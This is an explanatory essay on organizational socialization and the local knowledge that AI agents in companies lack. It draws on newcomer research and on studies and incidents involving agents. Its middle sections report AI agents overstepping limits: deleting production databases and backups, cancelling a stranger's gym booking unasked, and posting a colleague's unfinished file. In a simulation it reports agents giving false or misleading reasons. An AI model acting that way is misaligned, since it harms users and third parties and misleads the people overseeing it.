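# Organizational socialization and the local knowledge that AI agents lack

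## What does a newcomer to an organization have to learn, and what does an AI agent start without?

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns the knowledge, norms and behaviour needed to work as an insider. Researchers have studied it for about half a century, mostly among people starting new jobs. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found 256 studies that met the criteria for their review, *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, which describes the newcomer's path in the field's usual terms, from "outsider" to "insider". Onboarding is the part of socialization that the organization plans, such as the orientation day, the training course and the assigned mentor. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because much socialization is unplanned, as when a newcomer watches a colleague handle an awkward customer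 or asks at the next desk what an acronym means.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, search, chat and code. Even a highly skilled agent can begin work in a company knowing no more about it than a stranger does. Research on human newcomers provides a list of what there is to learn, but the list comes from an older kind of workplace. In *The Evolving Future of Work*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues warn that socialization theory rests on assumptions that fit today's work less and less well, partly because of new technology and remote work.

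### Before, during and after entry

Accounts of socialization usually divide it into three stages. The first, anticipation, happens before the first day, as people form expectations about the occupation and the particular employer. Someone who wants to teach has picked up a fair idea of what teachers do since childhood, and a candidate learns about an employer through job postings, annual reports and interviews. The second stage, encounter, begins when the newcomer starts the job and finds out how accurate those expectations were. Newcomers at this stage watch their colleagues, ask direct or indirect questions, and sometimes break a small rule to see what happens. In the last stage, settling in, their attention moves from coping with the change to doing the job, and colleagues start to ask their opinion and include them in decisions. The stages are a simplification, and a newcomer may be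 in two at once.

In *New-Employee Organizational Socialization*, Ellis, Bauer and Erdogan write that socialization lasts throughout the first year but is most intense early on. They treat the first 90 days as critical, partly because one study they cite found that insiders' support for newcomers declined after that point.

Kammeyer-Mueller and Wanberg (2003) followed newcomers in seven organizations, measuring them four times. Those who knew more about the organization before they joined later tended to score higher on task mastery, clarity about their role, integration with the work group and knowledge of the organization's politics.

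### Six domains, and where each one sits

Chao and colleagues (1994), in *Organizational Socialization*, listed what newcomers learn, and other researchers have used and criticized the list ever since. They ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, on data from 594 full-time professionals. It supported six domains: performance proficiency, people, politics, language, organizational goals and values, and history. The questions covered whether respondents had this knowledge, not where an organization keeps it, so the locations given below are a judgement based on how offices ordinarily run.

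Performance proficiency means understanding the role and what counts as doing it well. Job descriptions, procedures and manuals cover much of this. Records help too, since a newcomer can open last year's report and see what an acceptable one looks like. But the standard itself, such as how many unresolved issues a reviewer will accept, tends to be known only to the reviewer.

Goals and values are probably the best documented of the six, at least in their official form, since most large organizations publish a mission statement. But when two goals conflict, the real ranking lies in managers' shared habits of pursuing some goals and neglecting others.

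History covers past events, traditions and customs. The founding date is on the website, but the history a worker needs day to day, such as why the team dropped a supplier, is in old emails, closed support tickets or the memories of people who were there.

A short course can pass on some of this. Ohio State University's *Employee orientation programs help build commitment, study finds* reports that new employees who completed a three-hour orientation understood their employer's goals, values and history better than those who skipped it. People who skip an orientation may differ in other ways, so it is uncertain how much the course itself helped. Howard Klein, who co-authored the study, compared new employees to recent immigrants, who do not fully understand the language, history or culture of their new country.

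An organization's language includes its jargon, acronyms and slang. Some organizations keep a glossary, but more often documents use these terms without explaining them, because the writers are all used to them.

The people domain is mainly about whether the newcomer has formed working relationships and is accepted by colleagues. A directory can list names and job titles, but it can't supply those relationships. Thomas (1999), in a thesis on newcomers to the British Army and a professional services firm, argued for a further domain, knowing whom to turn to for help inside or outside one's own team. Thomas quotes an older interview in which a worker recalls that a colleague had a miserable first day because "He didn't even know the people or who to go to for help."

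Politics means who holds power and how that affects decisions. An organization chart shows formal power, but people almost never write down who has informal power, largely out of tact. Few managers would write in a handbook that one engineer's doubts will stop any proposal. Someone can be good at the work without knowing any of this, and Kammeyer-Mueller and Wanberg scored task mastery and political knowledge separately.

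In the studies that Thomas reviewed, newcomers consistently rated co-workers and supervisors as both the most available and the most helpful sources of information, ahead of alternatives such as formal orientation programmes. This is unsurprising, since much of what newcomers need to learn is known by their colleagues rather than written down.

Haueter, Macan and Winter (2003), in *Measurement of newcomer socialization*, criticize the six domains because questions within a single domain refer to different units. For example, the same scale includes one statement about knowing the organization's past and another about knowing the past of one's own team or department, though a person could easily know one history and not the other. Their own questionnaire separates the organization, the work group and the task, but these were still sometimes hard to tell apart. When five recent hires sorted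 55 draft questions into the three units, a majority chose the intended unit for only 41.

Within each unit, Haueter and colleagues also distinguish knowing facts from knowing how to behave. An employee may understand the organization's objectives and still not know "how to act to fit in with what the organization values". The same distinction applies to background material written for an agent, since a page of objectives covers only the facts.

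### How an agent starts a task

Developers first train the agent's underlying model on a very large body of text and other data. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. The weights contain whatever the model has retained about grammar, accounting or programming, and they usually stay fixed while the agent works.

When a task arrives, software assembles a text for the model. It contains standing instructions from the developer and from the company that deploys the agent, the request, and descriptions of the available tools. The company may add a context file, which holds standing instructions and background that the agent reads at the start. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The model then produces a first step, often a call to a tool, such as a search of the customer database. Software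 carries out the call and adds the result to the context window, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or stops to ask a question.

Permissions limit what any of those steps can reach, so an agent can't use a document in a folder it cannot open. Some agents also have agent memory, which consists of records from earlier tasks that software stores outside the model and supplies to it later. Without such records, an agent starting a new task on Wednesday won't have a correction that a colleague typed on Tuesday unless someone adds it to the instructions.

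Loading the whole company archive into the context window does not solve the problem. Context windows have grown from thousands to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, but they are still finite (Bakal, 2026, *Knowledge Activation*). Every token of background takes up room that the task could use.

### What general training cannot supply

Local knowledge is knowledge specific to one organization, team or client, whether or not anyone has written it down. General training supplies the rest of what a newcomer needs to know, including the occupation, its vocabulary and the common conventions of office life. In terms of the three stages, a trained model has had a great deal of anticipatory socialization for occupations, but only a little for particular employers, and only where they publish a good deal about themselves.

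Bakal, who works at Yahoo and writes about software engineering, describes models that have mastered general material, such as public programming interfaces and widely documented frameworks, but have never seen a company's private patterns. More training on public text cannot teach them these patterns, because the patterns were never public. The conventions of open-source projects, by contrast, are mostly in the code repository or already in the training data, so an agent's success on those projects is weak evidence of how it will do inside a private firm. A company can train a model further on its own records, but this supplies the missing knowledge only if the records contain it.

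Bakal also describes a cycle that tends to follow, in which the agent breaks a local convention by following a general one, the user corrects it, and the next attempt breaks another rule that nobody had mentioned. A new engineer goes through the same cycle over weeks and months. Bakal has a reason to stress the problem, since he proposes packaged instructions for agents as a remedy, but the basic point hardly depends on that, because a private delivery procedure is by definition absent from public text.

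The six domains mix general knowledge with local knowledge. Thomas reports three other researchers' criticism that Chao and colleagues' language questions mix the vocabulary of the occupation with that of the organization. The distinction matters for an AI agent because its training covers terms like "purchase order" but not a firm's nickname for its oldest warehouse. Performance proficiency likewise includes both how people generally do a job and how they do it at a particular organization.

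There is some evidence that knowledge in every domain is partly local. Chao and colleagues compared professionals who had stayed in their jobs with those who had changed jobs within the organization and those who had changed both job and organization. The groups answered differently on all six domains. They were different people, so the comparison cannot show what any one person lost by moving, but we would expect this pattern if some of each kind of knowledge applies only to the old job or organization.

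Knowledge can also be codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is recorded in a form others can read and reuse. Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and in some cases cannot state. Local knowledge can be codified, as a price list is, and tacit knowledge can apply beyond one organization, as when a cabinetmaker brings a feel for the grain of wood from one workshop to the next.

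Theorists disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be put into words. Much of what an office leaves unwritten clearly can be, but nobody wrote it down because nobody asked or because everyone in the room already knew it.

### An invented example: the revised delivery date

Suppose a fictional maker of industrial pumps, Harrow Pumps, uses an AI agent for office work. A manager types, "Send Calder Foods the revised delivery date." The agent can search the order system, the customer database and the shared email archive, and it can send email. Its general training is enough for it to write a clear and courteous message about a delay, but it would also need to know at least one thing from each domain.

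| Domain | What the agent would need | Where it sits at Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Performance proficiency | The date in the order system is when the factory finishes; the sales desk adds four working days for inspection before quoting it | Shared habit of the sales desk |
| People | Priya, the account manager, has promised Calder's buyer a phone call before any bad news arrives in writing | Priya's head |
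| Politics | The head of production expects to approve every new date, although the procedure names only the sales manager | Heads of the senior staff |
| Language | At Harrow "delivery" means that the pump leaves the warehouse; Calder takes it to mean arrival at the plant | Shared habit |
| Goals and values | Harrow would sooner quote a late date and keep it than quote an early one and miss it | The customer service policy, a document |
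| History | Harrow has already moved this order twice, and after the second time it agreed to explain any further change in writing | The email archive, a record |

The items in the last two rows are written down, and the agent could find both by searching, but the manager's one line gives it no reason to look for a promise about explanations. The other four are unwritten, yet each is short enough to fit in a table cell, and Priya or the sales desk could have typed them in five minutes at any time in the past several years.

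Priya would also know things that are harder to write down, such as how much apology this particular buyer wants and when it starts to sound like an excuse. She judges that from years of phone calls, and she might well be unable to give a colleague a rule for it.

The agent, meanwhile, has a date from its first query to the order system. The date is in the right format and belongs to the right order number, but nothing marks it as one that the sales desk never quotes to customers.

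## What errors does an agent make when it knows the procedure but not the practice?

An agent at Harrow Pumps could follow the written procedure for revising a delivery date, get the sales manager's approval, and still promise Calder Foods a date four working days too early. Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as procedures and managers describe it, from work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, even in principle, because every procedure assumes conditions that may not hold when the work is done.

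People also imagine their own work, but someone who plans a morning badly soon notices and changes the plan. Someone who writes a procedure for other people usually does so elsewhere, well in advance, with old or partial information, and gets little chance to correct it. Whoever writes an agent's standing instructions is usually in the same position.

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes mechanics who service airliners between flights. Their supervisors take a signature on the paperwork to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but the mechanic means that the job got done even though the right part was missing or the aircraft had to leave again in half an hour. Mechanics teach each other their workarounds and keep unofficial notes of them. As long as the aircraft fly safely, supervisors have no reason to suspect any of this.

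In a work-to-rule strike, employees put pressure on an employer by doing exactly what the written rules require and nothing more, and the work slows down or stops. Dekker cites these disputes as evidence that workers sometimes cannot obey every rule and still finish the job. Strikers want the slowdown and can choose readings of the rules that produce it, so a well-meaning agent with the same rulebook would probably do less harm. But the tactic could hardly work if the rulebook contained everything the job needs.

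Unofficial practice includes harmful shortcuts as well as useful ones, so it is not always better than procedure. Dekker describes the 1998 crash of a passenger aircraft near Halifax, Nova Scotia. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The fire spread and all 229 people on board died. The crew could not have known how bad the fire was, or whether skipping steps would have saved them. People in that position can fail by keeping to a rule that no longer fits, or by departing from it without knowing enough. An agent without local knowledge can fail in both ways. It cannot tell that a rule has lapsed, and if it is encouraged to use judgement, it has little to base that judgement on.

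### What the photocopier manuals left out

Two anthropologists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto studied this gap in the 1980s. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report published as a book in 1987, starts with an older comparison of navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards the destination and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when it follows a plan.

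On this view, a plan works like a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can see the ground, and Suchman argues that a plan likewise depends on someone who can look at the circumstances and work out what each step refers to. She studied a photocopier with a computerized "expert" help system, which its designers had built on the assumption that users' actions reflect plans. She found that the machine was insensitive to each user's particular circumstances.

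Today's agents have a large advantage over that help system because they read the result of each step before choosing the next. But they see only files, messages and tool output, so they miss cues such as a colleague's expression when someone mentions the delivery date.

The other anthropologist, Julian Orr, studied the technicians who repaired Xerox copiers and published the results in 1996 as *Talking About Machines*. Xerox gave the technicians manuals built as decision trees, in which each test led to another test or to a part to replace. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells one of the repair stories Orr recorded. Xerox had introduced an improved circuit board that no longer burned out when a component called a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the machine shut down and displayed error code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed several components to replace, but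 not the dicorotron. Occasionally the machine also displayed a second code, F066, whose entry led straight to the dicorotron. The technician who told the story had spent four hours on the fault with a colleague before they saw both codes together.

Someone who knew the manual perfectly but nothing else would have kept replacing good components. The missing knowledge was a short rule that a technician who sees E053 should keep running the machine until F066 appears. Xerox wrote the manual before the new board existed, so the manual could not have included this rule. It spread because technicians met for meals and told each other about strange faults.

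They did trust one part of the documentation, the schematic diagrams, which showed how the machine's systems were connected and so let a technician reason about causes. They objected to instructions that didn't explain the machine. In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991) drew on ethnographic research to argue more broadly that the ways people actually work usually differ fundamentally from those described in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions.

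### An AI agent on more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, examines "Team Agent", an AI agent deployed to over 20 teams in one large technology company. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses. It had its own account, as an employee would, and could read the chats, documents and bug reports that a team opened to it. People could ask it to summarize a thread or find a document, but its developers also designed it to file bugs, schedule meetings and send private messages unprompted. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams; 11 of the users were software engineers.

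Team Agent repeatedly treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It would bring stale or speculative notes into a live discussion "like it's the law of the land", as one user put it. When it found differences between versions of a document, it flagged them as contradictions, although the later version had replaced the earlier one. One team came in to a batch of notifications about these comments, and many of the developers spent part of the morning dealing with them. Team Agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for and nobody opened.

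The agent also had trouble with roles. On one team, it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president was in the reporting line but, as everyone on the team knew, did not deal with individual bugs.

Another user had left an unfinished poster in the team folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the user said that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. It had permission to open the file, but most colleagues would have understood from "can't wait" that the user wasn't ready for others to see the poster.

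Team Agent also made mistakes in chat. It took a sarcastic joke literally and privately messaged someone to object to the tone. It interrupted lively discussions to suggest that the participants meet, when they were happily settling their differences in the chat. One user pointed out that such an offer obliges two colleagues to turn down a meeting with each other that neither of them wanted. People in these channels use emoji reactions to show that they have noticed something or are dealing with it, so when Team Agent reacted to a request for help, others assumed that someone had taken it on, and the person who had asked got no help.

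The system that made these errors was otherwise capable. One user said that agents can be great at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong", a combination that is rare in people and makes an agent's competence hard to judge.

Some teams ran a single instance of the agent, with one shared memory, across several channels, such as a private channel for team leads and an open one for everybody. Users also worried that something the agent picked up in a space with 20 people would surface in one with 1,500. They described this as a concern and not as something that had happened, but some of them moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places the agent could not read. The developers had already excluded one-on-one conversations from the agent's context in group channels, so it could no longer use background there that a user had given it privately. A good programme manager uses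 such background all the time without repeating it.

One experiment gives some reason to take the worry seriously. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company's chat workspace in which agents divide up tasks on behalf of absent employees. Two of the agents could learn from private messages that their employees refused to work with a certain colleague, and other agents kept asking for reasons. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents disclosed the preference. A general instruction to protect private information cut this to 29%, and a strong, specific one cut it to 1%. But under the general instruction, 107 of the 135 agents that pursued the preference gave false or misleading reasons for it. The scenario was designed to create this conflict, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents leak secrets in ordinary offices.

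Team Agent's users also told the interviewers about benefits. When a technical lead asked it to find a good design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and that had got lost in chat, and the lead approved it. It persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread. It found a bug by a route that one user thought no human would have tried. It also took over a good deal of summarizing, scheduling and similar administration, and one user called it a "lifesaver". Some of this help came from the same unprompted behaviour that caused trouble elsewhere, so making the agent quieter would have removed some of the benefits.

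The study can show that these errors happen, but not how often. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative views, and relied on their memories without checking them against the agent's logs. Four of the 17 participants had used Team Agent for only a week. All of them worked at one company, where employees were already keen to try new AI systems. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although separate researchers ran the interviews and the analysis. The study also did not compare the agent with human newcomers, and a new programme manager might also have trusted an old document or tagged the wrong executive. Measuring how much these errors reduce an agent's performance requires a controlled experiment.

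### Missing knowledge and other causes of failure

Lack of context is only one possible reason an agent does something harmful inside a company. One test is whether the agent would have made the same mistake with the relevant local fact in its context window. If it had the fact, or could easily have looked it up, and still drew the wrong conclusion, the problem was weak reasoning. If it broke a clear rule it had been given, the problem was disobedience, as with the agents in *Trilemma* that disclosed the preference despite an instruction not to. Permissions can also contribute, because overly narrow access keeps an agent from finding what it needs and overly broad access lets a small misunderstanding do serious damage. Most real incidents involve more than one of these causes.

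An outage at Amazon in March 2026 is a fairly clear case of missing local knowledge. In a public statement, Amazon attributed one of several recent failures of its retail site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The tool made the same error as Team Agent, treating an old page as current, but here a person acted on it. The engineer evidently didn't know the page was outdated either, or didn't check.

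The extent of AI's role in the wider run of failures is disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have.

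The other well-documented case is messier. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how he lost the live system behind an online course platform in February 2026. He was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file" that records what already exists, but Grigorev had changed computers and the file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

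Until then, the problem was a missing local record. Grigorev then copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that resources created through Terraform are best removed through Terraform. That is sound as general practice, but the old file described the live platform, so the command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about 24 hours later.

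The agent did the worst damage after it had received the missing record. It did not check what the command would delete, which is a failure of reasoning, and it had permission to run the command. Grigorev also let the command run and blames himself for relying on the agent too much. Fortune (2026) identifies the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, which explains how the trouble began but leaves out the later steps. The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the existing platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

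Other incidents that look similar have less to do with local knowledge. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent as saying later that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not read the hosting company's documentation. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause, but if this explanation is roughly right, the agent needed to read the documentation before running a destructive command, and needed no inside knowledge of PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's chief executive put more of the blame on the hosting service, because a single call, made without confirmation, could erase both the data and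 its backups.

Permissions were also central to the dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division. According to a *Financial Times* account summarized by The Decoder, engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon rejected this account and, in a statement quoted in Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, blamed an engineer who was using a role with overly broad permissions.

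Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his agent in August 2026 to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), which advises the public on cyber security, noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. The agent was not quite disobedient, since nobody had given it a rule against this, but even a newcomer to the gym would know not to cancel other people's bookings.

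### Errors by the kind of knowledge that was missing

Apart from those cases, most of the errors fit the six domains that Chao and colleagues used for human newcomers. The table includes only the part of Grigorev's incident before the state file arrived.

| Domain | What the agent did not know | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Performance proficiency | Which discussions the team wanted written up | Team Agent turned brainstorming into documents that nobody opened |
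| People | A colleague did not want others to see a draft yet | It posted the link to the unfinished poster |
| Politics | Which senior people take part in routine work | It tagged a vice president in 16 bugs |
| Language | How colleagues joke, and what an emoji reaction signals | It objected to a sarcastic remark, and its reactions made requests for help look answered |
| Goals and values | The team valued open argument in the chat | It offered to mediate a healthy debate |
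| History | Which documents were out of date, and what already existed | It cited stale notes and flagged old versions as contradictions; Amazon's AI tool drew on an outdated wiki; Grigorev's agent began to rebuild a system that was already running |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, tagging the vice president could just as well go under performance proficiency, since handling bug reports properly includes knowing who works on them. History covers the most cases here, perhaps because people can point to a wrong document afterwards, while a tactless message may only annoy someone.

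The worry about shared memory fits the six domains less well, because they cover what a newcomer knows, and here the agent may know a fact but not who else is allowed to hear it. People find this hard too; one of Team Agent's users said that even the engineers sometimes could not tell which information they could share widely and which had to stay within the team.

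## How much does missing local knowledge cost a capable worker?

Team Agent's users could describe its mistakes but not how much harm they did. In people, researchers have studied the effect of missing local knowledge by following skilled workers into a new setting. A surgeon who operates at a second hospital, or an analyst who joins a rival bank, keeps their general skill but loses much of their local knowledge, so any fall in performance gives a rough estimate of how much that knowledge mattered. It is only a rough estimate because the worker usually leaves other things behind too.

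### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

In Pennsylvania in the mid-1990s, most heart surgeons were contractors rather than hospital employees, and about 30% operated at more than one hospital in an average quarter. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians they worked with were typically employed by just one. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) could therefore compare the same surgeon's performance at different hospitals at about the same time, so they did not have to separate the effect of changing hospitals from the effect of gaining experience.

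*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, a 2003 working paper by Huckman and Pisano, covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. They estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital using the patient's condition, the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital, and the number of bypass operations the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter. They counted operations at the same hospital separately from operations elsewhere. If skill were fully portable, practice at other hospitals would help as much as practice at the same one.

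Patients' risk of death was about a third of a percentage point lower when their surgeon had done about 18 more operations (one standard deviation) at the same hospital. The average patient's predicted risk was 1.8%, so this was a drop of nearly a fifth. Extra operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

The overall effect on deaths was smaller than that fraction suggests. Huckman and Pisano calculated that if every surgeon who split their time had operated only at their main hospital, about 12 fewer patients a year would have died, out of roughly 600 across the state. The calculation assumes that all the hospitals and surgeons were otherwise equally good. These surgeons also already knew their second hospital, though less well than their main one, so the effect might be larger for a complete newcomer.

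A busy surgeon may also get better results because the hospital values the business and assigns that surgeon its best staff. To test this, Huckman and Pisano controlled for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, a proxy for influence. Practice at the same hospital was still associated with lower mortality, but the difference between its effect and that of practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, so influence probably explains part of the effect.

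Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a surgeon with good results at one hospital may attract more patients there. *Does Practice make Perfect?* (Ramanarayanan, 2006) addresses this problem using Florida records from 1994 to 2003. When a surgeon retires, colleagues take over the patients and so get more practice for a reason unrelated to their skill. Each extra operation reduced mortality by nearly 1%, equally at every hospital where the surgeon worked. On this evidence, what surgeons learn transfers fully between hospitals. The Florida method is better suited to establishing cause, as long as departures are unrelated to the quality of the surgeons who stay. The two results conflict, and the surgeon data alone are only weak evidence that unfamiliarity with a hospital worsens a surgeon's results.

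The evidence about familiarity with particular colleagues is stronger. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used US Medicare claims for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14%. One possible reason, suggested by earlier research that Huckman and Pisano mention, is that well-practised surgical teams can often carry out a procedure with very little talking.

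### Star analysts who change banks

Wall Street stock analysts' performance should suffer less than most people's when they change jobs. In the 1990s, analysts who moved usually stayed in the New York area, followed the same industry and served the same clients. In interviews, 85% of people in the business said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, tested that belief on 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. They defined stars as analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine, which polls professional investors, ranked among the best in an industry in any of those years.

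Forty-six percent of the analysts who changed banks did poorly the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

But the decline varied greatly with the kind of move. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found the steepest decline among analysts who went to a less capable firm and among those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms also declined, but only for two years. Those who joined a better firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

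So lost resources account for a good part of the 20%. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information out of a company. At Merrill, an assistant would have had it in under an hour, and knowing the new bank better would not have made up for the lack of one. Moves between similar firms come closest to isolating the effect of local knowledge. Analysts who made those moves had weaker results for two years, then did as well as analysts who had stayed put.

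Even those two years may not all have been spent learning. Groysberg and colleagues describe managers who resented a new star's pay, avoided the newcomer and held back information. The rankings also come from clients' votes, which probably depend partly on how well a bank's sales staff promote its analysts. And some stars may have moved at their peak, when their results were about to decline anyway. The results of analysts who moved in teams are even harder to interpret, because these analysts knew the new bank no better than solo movers did, but they knew one another and there were more of them.

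People differ in how much they depend on a particular firm. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, reports that female stars, unlike male ones, often kept doing well after changing firms. He argues this is because they had relied less on internal networks, which men often dominated, and had chosen their new employers more carefully.

### The same agent with and without the right files

Researchers can change an AI agent's setting and keep everything else the same. Hua and Lian (2026) did this in *WorkWorlds* with PharmaCo, a pharmaceutical company they reconstructed from a real company's donated records, with identifying details removed. They set up six jobs, each with its own permissions, so that an agent could open only what the employee in that job could have seen on a given date. For some jobs that meant 775 files, most of them irrelevant to any one task.

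Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a change of supplier and assessing a product's shelf life. For every task, each expert picked the files that an agent would need, as designers of agent tests usually do. They could not add or summarize anything. Each selection contained 7 to 11 files.

Each of three agents, running on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then did every task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and four times with an expert's selection from it, for a total of 192 runs. Hua and Lian scored the finished work on 72 criteria, mostly using a language model as grader. Experts rechecked a sample of the scores and agreed with 93.8% of them. Hua and Lian also checked the log of each run to see whether the agent had opened the documents that each criterion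 depended on.

| | Everything the employee could see | Files an expert picked |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Failures in which the agent had not read the evidence | 175 | 63 |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

Agents scored 8.7 percentage points lower when working from the full set of files than from the experts' selections (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). With the full set, they read nearly twice as much and still missed documents they needed. When they found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the hundreds of irrelevant files did little visible harm beyond making the search harder. Hua and Lian calculated that agents with the full set would have passed 78.4% of the criteria if they had found the evidence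 as often as they did in the experts' selections, which would close the gap. This estimate may be too high if the evidence agents found unaided belonged to the easier criteria.

The effect varied a good deal between tasks. In the supplier audit, agents passed 59.4% of the criteria with the full set and 86.5% with the experts' files. In a task called "validation defense", they did 13 points worse with the experts' files, although they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that help a reader make sense of the evidence. In another task, one expert's first selection omitted a document that all 14 criteria depended on, and a later check caught the omission. Even industry experts can misjudge what is relevant to a task they wrote themselves.

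The drop also varied between agents. Grok 4.6 scored 12.8 points lower with the full set, while Claude Opus 5 scored 6.2 points lower. All three models date from March 2026, and later models may search better. The average comes from eight tasks at one company, so it is a poor guide to what agents would lose in other workplaces.

Still, the experiment shows why an agent's success with a prepared folder can mislead an employer. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that writing a review from a curated dossier is a different kind of work from writing one from a whole archive, because somebody has already selected the evidence for the dossier.

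### Knowledge that no file contains

WorkWorlds measures one part of local knowledge, the ability to tell which few of several hundred documents are relevant to a task. It doesn't measure knowledge that nobody recorded. Before the main runs, two other experts checked whether the employee's files held enough evidence for every criterion. They found one real gap, which the researchers filled. This makes the test fair, but nobody checks for gaps and fills them for an agent in an ordinary company.

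At Harrow Pumps, the promise to give a written explanation of any further delay is in the email archive, and an experiment like this could measure how often an agent finds it. The sales desk's habit of adding four working days is not in any file. If the researchers had written it down to include it, they would have been testing search again. PharmaCo was also not interactive, so an agent could not make up for a missing document by asking a colleague.

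A trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, came closer to measuring the effect of unrecorded knowledge, though it did not isolate that effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

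The researchers examined 21 possible reasons. They thought one likely contributor was implicit repository context, the undocumented knowledge of a project that its long-standing developers rely on and the AI tools lacked. They also suspected other causes, including unreliable AI output and developers' excessive faith in it. Because they did not vary the missing knowledge separately, nobody can say how much of the 19% it accounts for.

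Newer AI tools no longer seem to slow developers down. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The newer tools may still lack as much of a project's unwritten history as the older ones did, but have improved enough in other ways to outweigh it.

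### What most benchmarks hold constant

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of difficulty that such trials mix together. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people.

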